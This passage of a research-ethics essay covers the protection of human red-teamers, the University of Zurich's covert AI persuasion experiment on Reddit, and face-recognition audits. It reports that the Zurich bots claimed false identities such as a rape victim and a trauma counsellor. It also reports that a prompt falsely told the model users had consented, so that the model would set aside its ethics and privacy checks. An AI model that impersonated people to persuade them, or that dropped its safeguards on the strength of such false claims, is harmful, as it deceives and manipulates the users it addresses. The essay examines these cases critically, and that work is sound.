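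Anthropic gave a much fuller account of how it treated its workers. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, recruited 324 people in the United States, 307 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and 17 through the freelancing site Upwork. Together they made 38,961 attacks on Anthropic's models. The researchers asked them to get the assistant to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". After each message, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one, which gave Anthropic data for training safer models. Workers on Mechanical Turk earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations. Anthropic estimated that this came to at least California's minimum wage, then $15 an hour.

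Anthropic's researchers interviewed people who had managed content moderators and followed much of their advice. Before starting, workers saw a specific warning about the material and had to agree to the terms. They chose their own topics, and the researchers urged them to stay within their own tolerance for risk, take breaks, and alternate with less unpleasant tasks. A review board would probably have asked for similar protections.

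However, about 50 people made about 80 percent of the attacks, an average of more than 600 each. That would take each person up to 60 hours at the pace Ganguli and colleagues report. These people needed breaks the most, but Mechanical Turk workers were paid by the batch, so they lost income when they took one.

Ganguli and colleagues write that the red-teamers enjoyed the task and had no significant negative emotions, citing surveys and informal feedback. The ratings they publish come from a different task, in which 15 people reviewed transcripts of the attacks and returned 49 survey forms. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average score was 0.31 for feeling upset and 0.24 for feeling ashamed. These scores are somewhat encouraging, but the reviewers had better conditions than most of the attackers. They earned at least $20 an hour, shared a chat channel with the researchers, and could preview a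 transcript and skip it. The researchers also sent out the survey irregularly, and one person could be doing badly even if the average is low.

### The argument that red-teamers are part of the research team

The Common Rule probably covered neither study, because both were the work of private companies. A university team with a federal grant would have to decide whether its red-teamers were human subjects, which brings back the distinction between information about a person and information merely from one. Kaushik and colleagues support it with an argument from symmetry, which runs roughly as follows:

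1. If different people could do the same task, its status should depend on what the task involves and not on who does it.
2. Researchers often do the same tasks as crowdworkers. One team labels its own data, while another pays crowdworkers to label data for the same purpose.
3. A researcher who labels data is not experimenting on herself. The labels come from her, but they are about something else.
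4. A crowdworker who does the same labelling is therefore not a subject either, and is better seen as extra labour for the research team.

Kaushik and colleagues add that if interacting and producing information that a study uses were enough to make someone a subject, every laboratory scientist would be one, since members of any research team do both. They also consider an objection based on employment, where a union member and a non-member, or an employee and a contractor, can have different protections while doing identical work. They reply that prior agreements change what people are entitled to, but do not turn work into research participation or research participation into work.

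The second step is realistic for red-teaming, since many researchers attack chatbots themselves. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study, included several people at universities who described themselves as a "red teaming researcher". The interviewers asked them how they responded to harmful content and how their organisations protected their mental health. Under the symmetry argument, these people were not subjects when they attacked a model, but they clearly were when they answered the interviewers' questions. A member of a research team can still be a subject of someone else's study, or even of one run by their own employer.

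The argument works well for a project that studies only the chatbot, but many red-teaming projects also study the red-teamers, at least a little. In the Facebook study, for example, Xu and colleagues gave workers one of two sets of instructions and analysed how their behaviour changed. The newer instructions were to ask open questions about sensitive topics instead of using obvious profanity. They roughly doubled the odds that a worker would mark the bot's reply as unsafe, while the odds that the worker's own message was unsafe fell by about 30 percent. The team also found that workers became better at provoking the bots with practice, and that those who went on to do the most tasks were more successful.

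These findings are about people, and Kaushik and colleagues list studies that compare ways of instructing crowdworkers among the clear cases of human-subjects research. By that test, the Facebook workers look like subjects for that part of the analysis, although the chatbots were the main object of the study. Kaushik and colleagues raise a different worry about an earlier version of the same work. The researchers sorted the workers' messages into types of offensive language, so a later study could draw conclusions about which workers were inclined to use which type.

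Anthropic's study raises the same difficulty. Ganguli and colleagues ran a demographic survey, which 115 of the 324 workers completed. They also estimated how effective each worker was at eliciting harmful replies, mainly to rule out differences between workers as an explanation for differences between models. Collecting the demographic answers anonymously was good data minimisation, but it meant they could not check whether, for example, older workers attacked differently from younger ones.

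### The case for a broader reading

Shmueli, Fell and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Fair Pay*, doubt that anyone can separate the two kinds of information neatly. Labeling hate speech may reveal a worker's political views, and labeling emotions may reveal a worker's mood. They consider writing tasks the most likely to expose sensitive facts about the worker, and red-teaming is a writing task. They also cite University of Washington guidance that questions about what crowdworkers think, or "how they do something", usually concern the workers themselves. A board that followed this guidance, or Loyola University's similar approach, would probably treat most red-teamers as subjects.

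Shmueli and colleagues call the human-subject status of machine learning crowdworkers "a gray area" and warn that a blanket rule could put universities at a disadvantage while companies carried on as before. Kaushik and colleagues present the paper as holding that all these workers are human subjects, which is a stronger claim than it makes. Shmueli and colleagues are firmer on two narrower points. The first is that payment does not stop someone from being a subject, since researchers routinely pay volunteers for their time.

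The second concerns the permanent 14-character code that Mechanical Turk assigns to each worker. Amazon has used the same code for the worker's other activity on its sites, so a web search could lead to product reviews and then to a name. Shmueli and colleagues conclude that a researcher who obtains the code has identifiable private information, so limb (ii) of the definition applies whatever the study is about. If a university team stored these codes next to thousands of racist messages, the file could put the workers at risk. Replacing the codes with untraceable random ones, as suggested above for OpenAI's logs, would remove most of that risk and take almost no effort.

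Shmueli and colleagues found that only 14 of 703 papers mentioned IRB review or an exemption. None of the 14 were from 2015 or 2016 and ten were from 2019 or 2020, so the practice may have been spreading slowly. Far more of the 703 papers, 122, mentioned payment. Researchers evidently thought of crowdworkers much more often as people owed a fair wage than as people a study might harm.

The choice between the narrow and the broad reading has no legal effect for a company, but it matters for tests that the government runs. In 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), a programme with red-teaming as one of its three kinds of test. NIST is part of the Department of Commerce, which has adopted the Common Rule, so the rule can apply to NIST's tests, though not to Anthropic's. Whether ARIA's red-teamers were human subjects depends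 on what NIST recorded and analysed. They were subjects if it analysed how they experienced the sessions or which of them succeeded. If it used only a log of the systems' failures, a strict reader of "about whom" would say that they were not subjects.

### How to split a study and avoid review

The gap in limb (i) between collecting data and analysing it also lets a single team avoid review by splitting a study of red-teamers in two. Suppose a university team pays 200 people to attack a chatbot. Its first project analyses only the chatbot's replies, so on a strict reading the workers are not subjects. The team then removes all names and codes, and its second project uses the anonymous conversations to study what sort of person writes the most convincing racist abuse. The second project may not need review either, although a single project that did both would need it.

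Kaushik and colleagues call this a loophole because the workers go through the same thing whether or not the study is split. Researchers may use it in good faith, since they often think of new questions only after they have the data. Removing names protects the workers from exposure but doesn't give them a say in whether anyone studies them.

Kaushik and colleagues propose adding "releases" to limb (i), so that it covers an investigator who obtains information through interaction and then "uses, studies, analyzes, or releases" it. A team that planned to publish its red-team conversations would then need approval before collecting them, if others could use the data to ask questions about the workers. This would have helped with public datasets such as Facebook's and Anthropic's if universities had produced them. Kaushik and colleagues recognise that it would not stop a team from keeping its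 data private and running the second project itself. For that case, they suggest that boards review a group of linked studies together. The suggestion is sensible, but researchers would have to predict questions they have not yet thought of, and return to the board whenever their plans changed.

### How much harm does the work do?

Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Testing AI Tests Us* that red-teaming is a serious hazard to mental health. If they are right, the debate over legal status matters more. They call the work "interactional labor". A red-teamer plays a malicious user, imagines what harm that user might want to do, gets the model to produce harmful material, documents it, and starts again. Red-teamers therefore help to create the material, unlike content moderators, who see what other people have made.

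Pendse and colleagues think that this active role adds a risk of moral injury, the guilt or shame people can feel after acting against their own moral beliefs. They draw on research into other groups. Veterans who killed someone in war have more symptoms of post-traumatic stress than those who did not, even after accounting for how much violence they saw. Some actors who play ill or traumatised characters take on their symptoms. The most relevant comparison is probably a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a character they knew to be artificial. They showed physical signs of stress, though the effect was weaker when the character communicated only by text.

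These parallels make the hazard plausible but don't show how common it is. Killing a person, as a soldier may have done, is very different from making a computer produce a paragraph. Shmueli and colleagues had guessed the opposite about writing and reading, that psychological harm was less likely when crowdworkers produce text than when they label it. But they were thinking of ordinary writing tasks, such as composing a story about some pictures, so the two papers do not quite contradict each other.

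Pendse and colleagues write that red-teamers report moral injury, poor sleep, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and symptoms of post-traumatic stress. Their direct evidence comes mainly from one study, along with a newspaper essay by two people who had done the work. The study, *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024), surveyed 67 people and interviewed 22 in the summer of 2023. Most of them were content moderators or data labellers. Only nine of the people surveyed did any red-teaming, and only four did it exclusively. Of the people interviewed, seven did some red-teaming and one did only that.

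The interviews support the idea of moral injury. One person described reading white supremacist blogs to learn the language and then using it at work. Zhang and colleagues report that the better people were at getting a model to produce harmful output, the worse they could feel about themselves. The survey figures are less alarming. Sleep quality averaged 3.46 out of 5, between fair and good, and nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare, at 2.56 on a seven-point scale. People who spent more hours with harmful content slept worse, but that correlation is for the whole sample, not for red-teamers alone, and the study had no comparison group. The red-teamers spent a median of 15 hours a week on such content, while most of the sample spent 30 to 40.

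When Zhang and colleagues later showed their findings to 14 workers, moral injury was among the three problems the workers were least inclined to accept as accurate. Only one of the 14 described themselves as an AI tester, however, so their response is weak evidence about red-teamers either way. The study shows that some red-teamers suffer in the ways Pendse and colleagues describe, but it can't show what share of them do or whether they fare worse than moderators.

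The findings may be correct, but they have less independent support than the number of papers suggests. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024), which Pendse and colleagues also cite, concedes that "there is little empirical research" on the psychological effects of red-teaming, and its evidence for moral injury comes from an earlier study of the same kinds of content worker. Jina Suh of Microsoft Research co-wrote both *AURA* and the paper by Pendse and colleagues.

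Research on content moderators is more extensive. *I've Seen Enough* (2025) compared moderators in the United States with people in technical support and data labelling, and also surveyed contractors in other countries. It reports that some moderators may have a higher risk of mental health problems, but does not conclude that the work causes them. It also suggests that repeated exposure, pressure from employers and poor support could produce a similar pattern among red-teamers. This is a reasonable inference, but the study did not test it.

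### An experiment on red-teamers themselves

Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) measured the effects directly in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*. They recruited 20 current and former students of South Korean universities outside Seoul, whom many Koreans regard as inferior to graduates of the capital's leading universities. The participants completed psychological questionnaires before and after spending up to 45 minutes trying to make chatbots express this prejudice.

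Distress and negative feelings rose by amounts that psychologists would call large. Participants also became more conscious of the stigma and thought less of their group, though their individual self-esteem did not change significantly. Five of the 20 reacted badly enough that the researchers recommended follow-up support. One of them reported a pounding heart and had begun to accept the insults instead of contesting them. Yet 14 of the 20 wanted more time, and participants said that protecting other people from biased AI gave them a sense of purpose.

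This is the best evidence so far that red-teaming itself can upset people, but it covers only the immediate reaction to a short session. The study had no comparison group that only read the same insults, so it can't show whether provoking a chatbot is worse than reading its output. Kim and colleagues also chose people who had felt discomfort over the stereotype, and the insults concerned their own identity, whereas most red-teamers attack a wider range of topics. But the team had screened out seven applicants with signs of trauma, so an unscreened group might have reacted more strongly.

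The university's IRB approved the study, and the participants were clearly human subjects. The recruitment notice warned about offensive content, and the researchers explained the consent form aloud before starting. Participants could stop at any time and keep the full payment of $38, and one stopped ten minutes early. Researchers with training in counselling psychology watched for distress. After the task, participants did a breathing exercise, had a debriefing and received information about free counselling. Nobody later reported lasting distress.

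The symmetry argument does not fit this kind of red-teaming. Kim and colleagues needed people who had lived with the prejudice, and a researcher from a prestigious university could not have replaced them. Developers have good reason to want such testers, who notice slights that others miss. One red-teamer told Zhang and colleagues that a team should not consist entirely of white men, but also that repeated exposure to insults about oneself can have long-term effects. The Belmont principle of justice applies directly, because people already hurt by a prejudice would do the most painful part of the work, even if their group stood to benefit.

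The minimal-risk standard could make this worse. If a board compares the study's risk with each participant's own daily life, it may decide that people who often hear an insult outside the study can safely hear more of it inside. People with harder lives would then get less protection. A board should compare the risk with the daily life of people in general, and by that measure 45 minutes of targeted contempt seems to exceed minimal risk.

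### Research review and workplace law

If red-teamers are often not research subjects, other rules have to protect them. Kaushik and colleagues accept this and point to labour standards and workplace safety. Pendse and colleagues argue that employers must provide red-teamers with psychological support, just as they must provide firefighters with protective clothing, because the hazard comes with the job.

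IRBs and workplace law protect people in different ways. An IRB can block a study before it starts, and it requires informed consent and the freedom to leave. But its protection is limited to the study, and the Common Rule does not require anyone to compensate a participant who is harmed. Workplace law does not require a committee to approve a job in advance, but an employer's duties last as long as the job does, which suits a person who red-teams every week for years. However, an employee who leaves an unpleasant assignment may well lose the job, whereas a research subject can withdraw without penalty.

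American safety law is also poorly suited to psychological harm. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to keep the workplace free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause "death or serious physical harm". Guilt and broken sleep are hard to count as serious physical harm. State workers' compensation schemes differ in how far they cover a mental injury without a physical one.

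A larger problem is that labour laws mostly protect employees. Crowdworkers are usually independent contractors, and many professional red-teamers work on short contracts. A Mechanical Turk worker who attacks a chatbot for a private company is therefore likely to fall outside both labour law and research-ethics review. Kaushik and colleagues are right to treat such work as a matter for labour law, but in the United States that law largely excludes these workers.

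In January 2025, a group of contractors sued Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, in a federal court in California. They alleged that they had to write prompts about violence and abuse without proper psychological support, and that the work had damaged their mental health. The complaint describes much the same activity as the red-teaming studies do, but the workers brought it as a labour dispute.

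The type of contract also affects what help people get inside a company. All the workers in the survey by Zhang and colleagues had access to professional support, but only five of the nine red-teamers had used it. One interviewee said that wellbeing sessions "are not for vendors", meaning staff supplied by an outside firm. Volunteers and crowdworkers get only the support that organisers choose to offer, according to *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem*.

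Developers could adopt most of the useful protections without settling anyone's legal status. They could describe the material honestly before people sign up, pay by the hour, cap the hours, and let anyone drop a topic or stop without losing promised pay. Pendse and colleagues add ideas from other professions, such as the exercises actors use to step out of a role, and regular conversations with colleagues who do the same work. They cite a study of content moderators in which talking to colleagues was associated with lower distress but using mental-health services was not, perhaps because people seek professional help when they already feel bad. Crowdworkers at home have no colleagues to talk to, and nobody has yet shown that these measures work for red-teamers.

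Changes to the task may help more. Under Facebook's newer instructions, workers wrote less abuse but drew more unsafe replies from the bots, so testing improved while their exposure fell. One red-teamer whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed preferred to work from a prepared list of prompts because it was reassuring not to have invented them.

Automated attacks could do much of the work now done by people, but Pendse and colleagues warn that automation may also change the work that remains. Programs would handle the familiar kinds of abuse, and people would get the cases that programs can't yet generate, which may be the most disturbing.

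## The University of Zurich's covert persuasion test on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich tested whether an AI model could persuade people on r/ChangeMyView, a debating forum on Reddit. They posted AI-written comments there. The users thought they were arguing with another person and, unlike red-teamers, did not know they were part of a test. An ethics committee had looked at the plan and advised changes, but the researchers went ahead without making all of them.

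The forum has almost four million members. A user posts an opinion, other people argue against it, and the user awards a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. These deltas gave the researchers a ready-made way to measure persuasion. The forum's rules ban undisclosed bots and AI-written comments.

### How the experiment worked

The researchers described their method in *Can AI Change Your View?*, an anonymous summary of their preliminary results. They first filtered out posts that required knowledge of events after 2023, then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions:

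- In the generic condition, the models saw only the post.
- In the personalised condition, they also received a guess at the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. Another model had inferred these from the author's last 100 posts and comments.
- In the community-aligned condition, the replies came from a model that the researchers had trained on past comments that won deltas, so that it would pick up the forum's style.

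For each post, the system drafted 16 replies and a judge model chose the best in a knockout tournament. One of the researchers' accounts then posted the winner, usually after about 15 minutes so that a fast reply would not look suspicious. A team member read every comment before it was posted to check that it was not harmful or unethical.

That check did not stop the accounts from claiming false identities. According to the forum's moderators, one account posed as a rape victim, another as a trauma counsellor and another as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments after Reddit allowed the moderators to release them, and found that about 43 percent contained a first-person claim to some identity. A language model labelled the comments, and the category includes harmless claims about a job as well as claims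 of trauma, so the figure does not show how many comments were as troubling as the moderators' examples. But false identities were clearly routine, and choosing the most persuasive of 16 drafts may well have favoured them.

404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces the profiling prompt, which falsely told the model that the users had consented to the study and donated their posts, and that it could therefore ignore questions of ethics and privacy. The researchers had decided not to seek consent, and presumably included this claim to stop the model from refusing. If so, they used a false statement to override a safeguard.

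### What the researchers found

The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because the rest were later deleted. Personalised replies won a delta 18 percent of the time, generic replies 17 percent and community-aligned replies 9 percent, compared with about 3 percent for human commenters. The researchers concluded that AI was three to six times as persuasive as people, and that personalised replies did better than 98 percent of the forum's most successful debaters.

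The comparison with humans is weaker than it appears. The researchers randomised posts among the three AI conditions but not between AI and people. Each AI reply was selected from 16 drafts and answered a post chosen to suit the model's knowledge, while the human baseline included casual replies from anyone who chose to comment. The researchers also don't explain whether they left deleted posts out of the baseline, which matters if people are more likely to delete a post when the discussion goes badly. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or about 8 percent. That is well above the human rate but about half the rate of the two better conditions in the smaller sample.

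A delta is also a poor measure of belief. It may mean that the poster changed their mind, or only that they thought a reply made a good point, and nobody followed up with posters to see whether any change lasted. Some of the posters may have been bots themselves.

The researchers wrote that users never raised concerns that the comments might be AI-generated. However, The Washington Post's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025) reports that the researchers later told the forum they had started with 34 accounts, 21 of which were shadow-banned within two weeks. A shadow-banned account can still read and post, but nobody else sees its posts. Reddit had evidently found something suspicious about most of the accounts.

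The most useful result for a review board is that profiling, the most intrusive part of the study, made no detectable difference. Personalised and generic replies differed by about one percentage point, and their plausible ranges overlap almost entirely (13 to 25 percent and 12 to 23 percent).

### What the ethics committee advised

The ethics committee of the University of Zurich's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences received the plan in April 2024, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. The Reddit study was one of four in a project on whether AI could reduce political polarisation, and the only one that used bots. The committee called it "exceptionally challenging" and told the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules.

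The researchers could not have followed all of this advice and still run the experiment, because the forum banned undisclosed AI comments. The committee had in effect advised against the study, but only as a recommendation, and the researchers later described the study as approved.

The researchers were free to ignore the advice because the committee couldn't enforce it. A university spokesperson told 404 Media that the committee's assessments "are not legally binding" and that researchers are responsible for their own projects. Swiss law requires approval from an ethics committee for research on human diseases and the human body, but presumably not for an experiment on political argument. By contrast, an American IRB can refuse a study that the Common Rule covers, and the institution can't overrule that decision.

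It is also unclear who was responsible for the study once it began. The university told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the experiment started, and that nobody at the university was working on it at the time. Yet the moderators say the university's ethics commission told them it had given the principal investigator a formal warning. Both statements could be true if the principal investigator and the lead researcher were different people, but the university has not named anyone. If a researcher can have a plan reviewed at one institution and carry it out after leaving, the review gives participants very little protection.

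### What happened after the disclosure

The researchers contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended, and asked to tell the forum what they had done. The moderators wanted an apology and a promise not to publish. According to The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025), the researchers refused, and the two sides argued for more than a month. The moderators told the forum themselves on 26 April.

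At first the university defended the project. In a reply to the moderators' complaint, quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, it said that the study gave important insights, that "the risks (e.g. trauma etc.) are minimal", and that suppressing publication would be disproportionate. Two days after the moderators' post, Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands without specifying them. Reddit banned the accounts. Within days the researchers decided not to publish, and they later apologised in full. The university promised that the committee would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities before experiments on them. One researcher told a colleague that the team was receiving dozens of death threats.

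Zurich's data protection commissioner, Dominika Blonski, told Swissinfo she was concerned about the apparent profiling of users. She had not opened a formal investigation because she first had to establish whether the university or individual researchers had run the study. No case heading in her office's annual report (datenschutz.ch, *Tätigkeitsbericht 2025*) mentions the experiment. The office may still have made a finding, but the absence of a heading suggests that the case was not one of its main concerns that year.

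### Would the study have qualified for a waiver of consent?

Swiss rules governed the experiment, so the Common Rule did not apply. How an American board would have judged the experiment is still relevant because the Common Rule, unlike the Zurich committee's advice, sets out when researchers may proceed without consent.

The forum's users would clearly have been human subjects, because the researchers communicated with them, changed what they saw and analysed how they reacted. The exemption for benign interventions would not have applied, since nobody had agreed in advance to take part or to be misled. The researchers would therefore have needed a waiver, which requires a study to meet five conditions.

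The risk must be minimal. The researchers could argue that it was, because people come to this forum to have their views attacked and strangers lie on the internet every day. A plain argument about house prices would probably pass, but an invented rape victim who draws a real victim into conversation is much harder to defend. In *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors*, an interview with the Swiss research magazine Horizons, the University of Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst says that the fake trauma therapist probably took the study out of the low-risk category.

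The research must also be impracticable without the waiver. The researchers' case was strongest here, because a user who knows that a comment comes from an AI in an experiment will not react like one who doesn't. But whether secrecy was necessary depends on how narrowly one frames the research question. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), volunteers gave informed consent and then talked to a partner without being told whether it was a person or an AI. Other researchers recruit people who have agreed to deception in general. *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* drew its participants from a recruitment site where 87 percent of people had accepted this when they signed up, often months earlier, so they were unlikely to have it in mind. These methods can show whether AI persuades people better than humans do, but not whether it persuades people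 who don't know that they are in any study. A board would have had to decide whether learning this justified the waiver.

Any identifiable private information must be necessary to the study. The Zurich team could have replied that this requirement did not apply because Reddit posts are public and most users write under pseudonyms. That would have been a reasonable argument under the regulation, although a guess at someone's ethnicity and politics based on 100 scattered comments reveals more than any single comment does. In any case, two of the three experimental conditions needed no profiles. A board could have asked the team to run those two first and apply again if there was a good reason to add profiling.

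The waiver must not harm the subjects' rights and welfare. Users had joined a forum whose rules banned undisclosed bots, and the researchers knowingly broke those rules. Whether that protection counts as a "right" in the regulation's sense is debatable. At least mild harm to welfare is easier to find. Logan MacGregor, a moderator, told The Washington Post that he felt violated.

Finally, subjects should receive relevant information afterwards where appropriate. The researchers planned to disclose the study, and they were not solely to blame for the delay after March. But someone who changed their mind in November because of a made-up personal story could not learn that it was made up until late April. Subjects who consent to a study can be debriefed much sooner. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), everyone the AI had tried to mislead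 received a corrective debriefing before leaving.

The experiment as the team ran it would therefore probably have failed review, mainly on risk and welfare. A version without profiles, invented identities or sensitive topics would have had a reasonable chance of passing.

Hurst's test for omitting consent is close to the American one. The risk must be no greater than that of daily life, the question must be unanswerable by any other method, and the knowledge must be worth it. Researchers must then tell participants as soon as possible, explain why they did not ask, and let them withdraw their data. Hurst admits that she might not have foreseen that the AI would pose as an abuse victim. A committee can't read everything a model will write in advance, as it can with a questionnaire, because the model writes something new for each participant, but it could reduce the problem by asking for a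 sample of the system's output before it decides.

### The researchers' defence

The researchers argued that earlier tests of AI persuasion took place in artificial settings, often with paid participants, and could not show how people behave when they are "unaware of persuasive attempts". Platforms and governments need to know if propaganda bots work. The people who run such bots do not ask for consent, so an experiment that warns everyone first may underestimate the danger. The researchers also noted that their accounts posted only 10 to 15 comments a day, in a forum that receives about 7,000.

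These are serious reasons. Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at Oxford, accepts that high social value can justify deception in research, although she calls informed consent a cornerstone of research ethics. The threat was also already present, so the experiment probably added little to the deception Reddit's users faced.

But the argument from realism sets no obvious limit on how much harm a test may do. Malicious operators would invent rape victims and profile their targets, so a perfectly realistic test would do the same, and the more closely it imitated them, the more harm it would do. At some point researchers have to accept a less realistic test. The Zurich team did accept some limits by checking its comments for harm, but it chose those limits itself, and they were the wrong ones.

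The researchers also learned less from the extra realism than they had hoped. Dominique Sprumont, who chairs the research ethics commission of the Swiss canton of Vaud, called the project's scientific quality "more than dubious" and said that "bad science is bad ethics." That is harsh for a preregistered experiment with random assignment, but the weak human baseline and the missing posts do limit the conclusions it can support. Christian Tarsney, a philosopher at the University of Texas, told The Atlantic that the general finding fits what laboratory studies had already shown. The researchers then decided not to publish, so their subjects bore the risks of a study that never led to a finished paper.

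### Harm to a community

The moderators would still have had a complaint even if every person who received an AI reply had agreed to it in advance, because thousands of other people read the discussions, some of them joined in, and all of them relied on the forum's promise that they were talking to humans. Sarah Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell University, asked whether people would keep trusting that promise, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't.

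The Common Rule barely covers effects on a forum or on readers who never dealt with the bots, because neither counts as a human subject. Jaidka and Ahmed suggest that future guidelines may need to include community consultation and a ban on impersonation in places meant for debate.

Hurst goes further and argues that researchers who work in a community need the consent of whoever has authority over it. The rule was originally meant for rural communities but also applies to schools, where researchers ask the administration before they approach the pupils. She would have required permission from the moderators, who say they would have refused, as the researchers may have guessed. The moderators objected to researchers manipulating members without asking, not to research in general, and gave Retraction Watch a list of studies in which the forum had taken part.

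Giving moderators a veto also has drawbacks. Moderators are volunteers, usually unelected, and may have reasons to block research that would embarrass them. A study of whether moderators censor one political side, or of recruitment in an extremist forum, could hardly depend on their permission. It would be better to require researchers to consult moderators in every case and let a review board overrule a refusal for strong, written reasons. Such reasons are hard to see in the Zurich case, because the moderators would have based their refusal on the rule that made the forum worth studying.

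Several scholars compared the case with Facebook's emotional-contagion study. For one week in 2012, Facebook secretly changed users' news feeds to see whether more positive or negative content would affect what they posted, and found a small effect. The company later admitted it had handled the study badly. The Zurich bots, by contrast, addressed people directly and lied about who they were. Casey Fiesler, who studies online communities at the University of Colorado, thought the Reddit experiment felt "a lot more personal."

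### A milder experiment on Reddit

Covert research on Reddit continued after the scandal. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave small awards to Reddit users between April 2025 and January 2026. Each award came with a short compliment or an explanation that the user had won a lottery, and the sender appeared to be either a person or a bot. The London School of Economics gave the study ethical approval, but the researchers did not ask the 2,442 users in the sample for consent.

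Oda and colleagues avoided most of what had gone wrong in the Zurich experiment. They excluded forums about politics, mental health and self-help, screened out individual posts on sensitive subjects, and did not try to change anyone's opinions. The deception was mild. The accounts presented as human were automated, and the compliments were unrelated to what the recipients had written. An American review board could easily have accepted this as minimal risk. When the awards showed no clear benefit, the team concluded that collecting more data would be ethically problematic.

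Their debriefing is less convincing. They plan to describe the study in one public post when it is published, rather than by private message, because they think users would not remember the award. Many people in the study will never see that post. The team had already sent most of them a message with the award, so it could have sent a second one, and a person who has forgotten the award may still want to know that researchers downloaded their complete activity history. The team also gave awards using software that imitates a person clicking in a browser, because Reddit had removed the function that let outside programs give them automatically. University approval evidently still does not guarantee that researchers will respect a platform's wishes.

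### OpenAI's closed test

OpenAI used the same forum to measure persuasion without posting anything on it. In an evaluation it reported in early 2025, its models wrote replies to existing posts in a closed setting, and paid raters judged how persuasive they were compared with human replies to the same posts. The forum's moderators contrasted this evaluation favourably with the Zurich study because OpenAI had worked from a downloaded copy of the forum "without experimenting on non-consenting human subjects."

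The closed test was considerably less realistic than Zurich's. The raters assessed arguments about somebody else's opinion, and a person can call an argument persuasive without being moved by it. They also knew they were rating arguments for a company, and the original author could not reply. OpenAI's design was better in one respect, though. It compared human and AI replies to the same posts, so differences between the posts could not explain the result.

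The raters could agree to take part, but the people whose posts OpenAI used had no such choice. The Common Rule would rarely require their consent, because it exempts research on publicly available information. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), which ran models on public posts from the same forum and left out usernames, likewise states that it needed no IRB approval. That is probably correct, but people may still object to exempt research. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* describes researchers who had ethical approval but retracted their paper after it distressed the online community they had studied. Users who posted opinions to hear other views had not agreed to help OpenAI measure how well its products can change people's minds. The intrusion was small, since nobody contacted or deceived these users, and it seems justified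 because it avoided a covert experiment.

In April 2025, the month the Zurich experiment became public, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. The framework therefore no longer required OpenAI to measure how persuasive a model was before releasing it. OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through its rules on how people may use its models and by investigating misuse.

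## Face-recognition audits and tests for leaked personal data

OpenAI could test persuasion without approaching anyone on Reddit, though the test was less realistic. Other evaluations are harder to run without real people's data. An auditor needs photographs of dark-skinned women to find out whether face-recognition software makes more mistakes on them. A tester has to compare a language model's output with real phone numbers to find out whether it repeats them. The people concerned rarely hear about either test. Those the evaluators never deal with can be human subjects only under limb (ii), which covers identifiable private information.

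### How the early audits found their faces

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018) tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classify a person's gender from a photograph. Existing test sets contained mostly light-skinned faces, so the two researchers built their own from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist graded each person's skin on the six-type Fitzpatrick scale. The worst program misclassified 34.7 percent of the darker-skinned women, while no program misclassified more than 0.8 percent of the lighter-skinned men.

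Politicians were a careful choice of test subjects because they hold public office and parliaments publish their portraits. But a test set of politicians contains no teenagers and few poor people, and it can be used for only a few kinds of test.

In *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) ran a broader audit and used it to examine the ethics of their own method. They collected photographs of 80 celebrities, 20 from each of four groups (darker-skinned and lighter-skinned men and women), and tested software from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai on tasks such as guessing age and detecting smiles. The photographs came from a public collection of film and Wikipedia images, and the ethnicity labels came from fan websites.

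The first conflict Raji and colleagues describe is between representing a group and protecting its members. About 82 percent of the labelled photographs in the source collection showed white people and 7 percent showed Black people. To get equal groups, the team had to take a larger share of the Black celebrities' photographs, so each of those photographs was more likely to be in the test. They put the difference at twofold. Their own counts suggest about elevenfold, although they may have meant a narrower pool. Either way, the group that the audit was meant to help carried more of the privacy risk, which is a problem under the Belmont principle of justice.

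Consent was the second difficulty. Raji and colleagues would have preferred to ask for people's consent first, but considered the celebrities "effectively unreachable". Letting people opt out would have achieved little, since most would never learn they were in the dataset, and each removal would have made later results harder to compare with earlier ones. The team writes that the dataset lacks children for legal reasons, but lists its youngest face as age 14.

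Raji and colleagues describe two projects that took greater liberties with people's images. IBM built its *Diversity in Faces* dataset from photographs that people had uploaded to Flickr under open licences, without expecting anyone to use them for face recognition. A start-up made a deal with the government of Zimbabwe for access to millions of citizens' faces.

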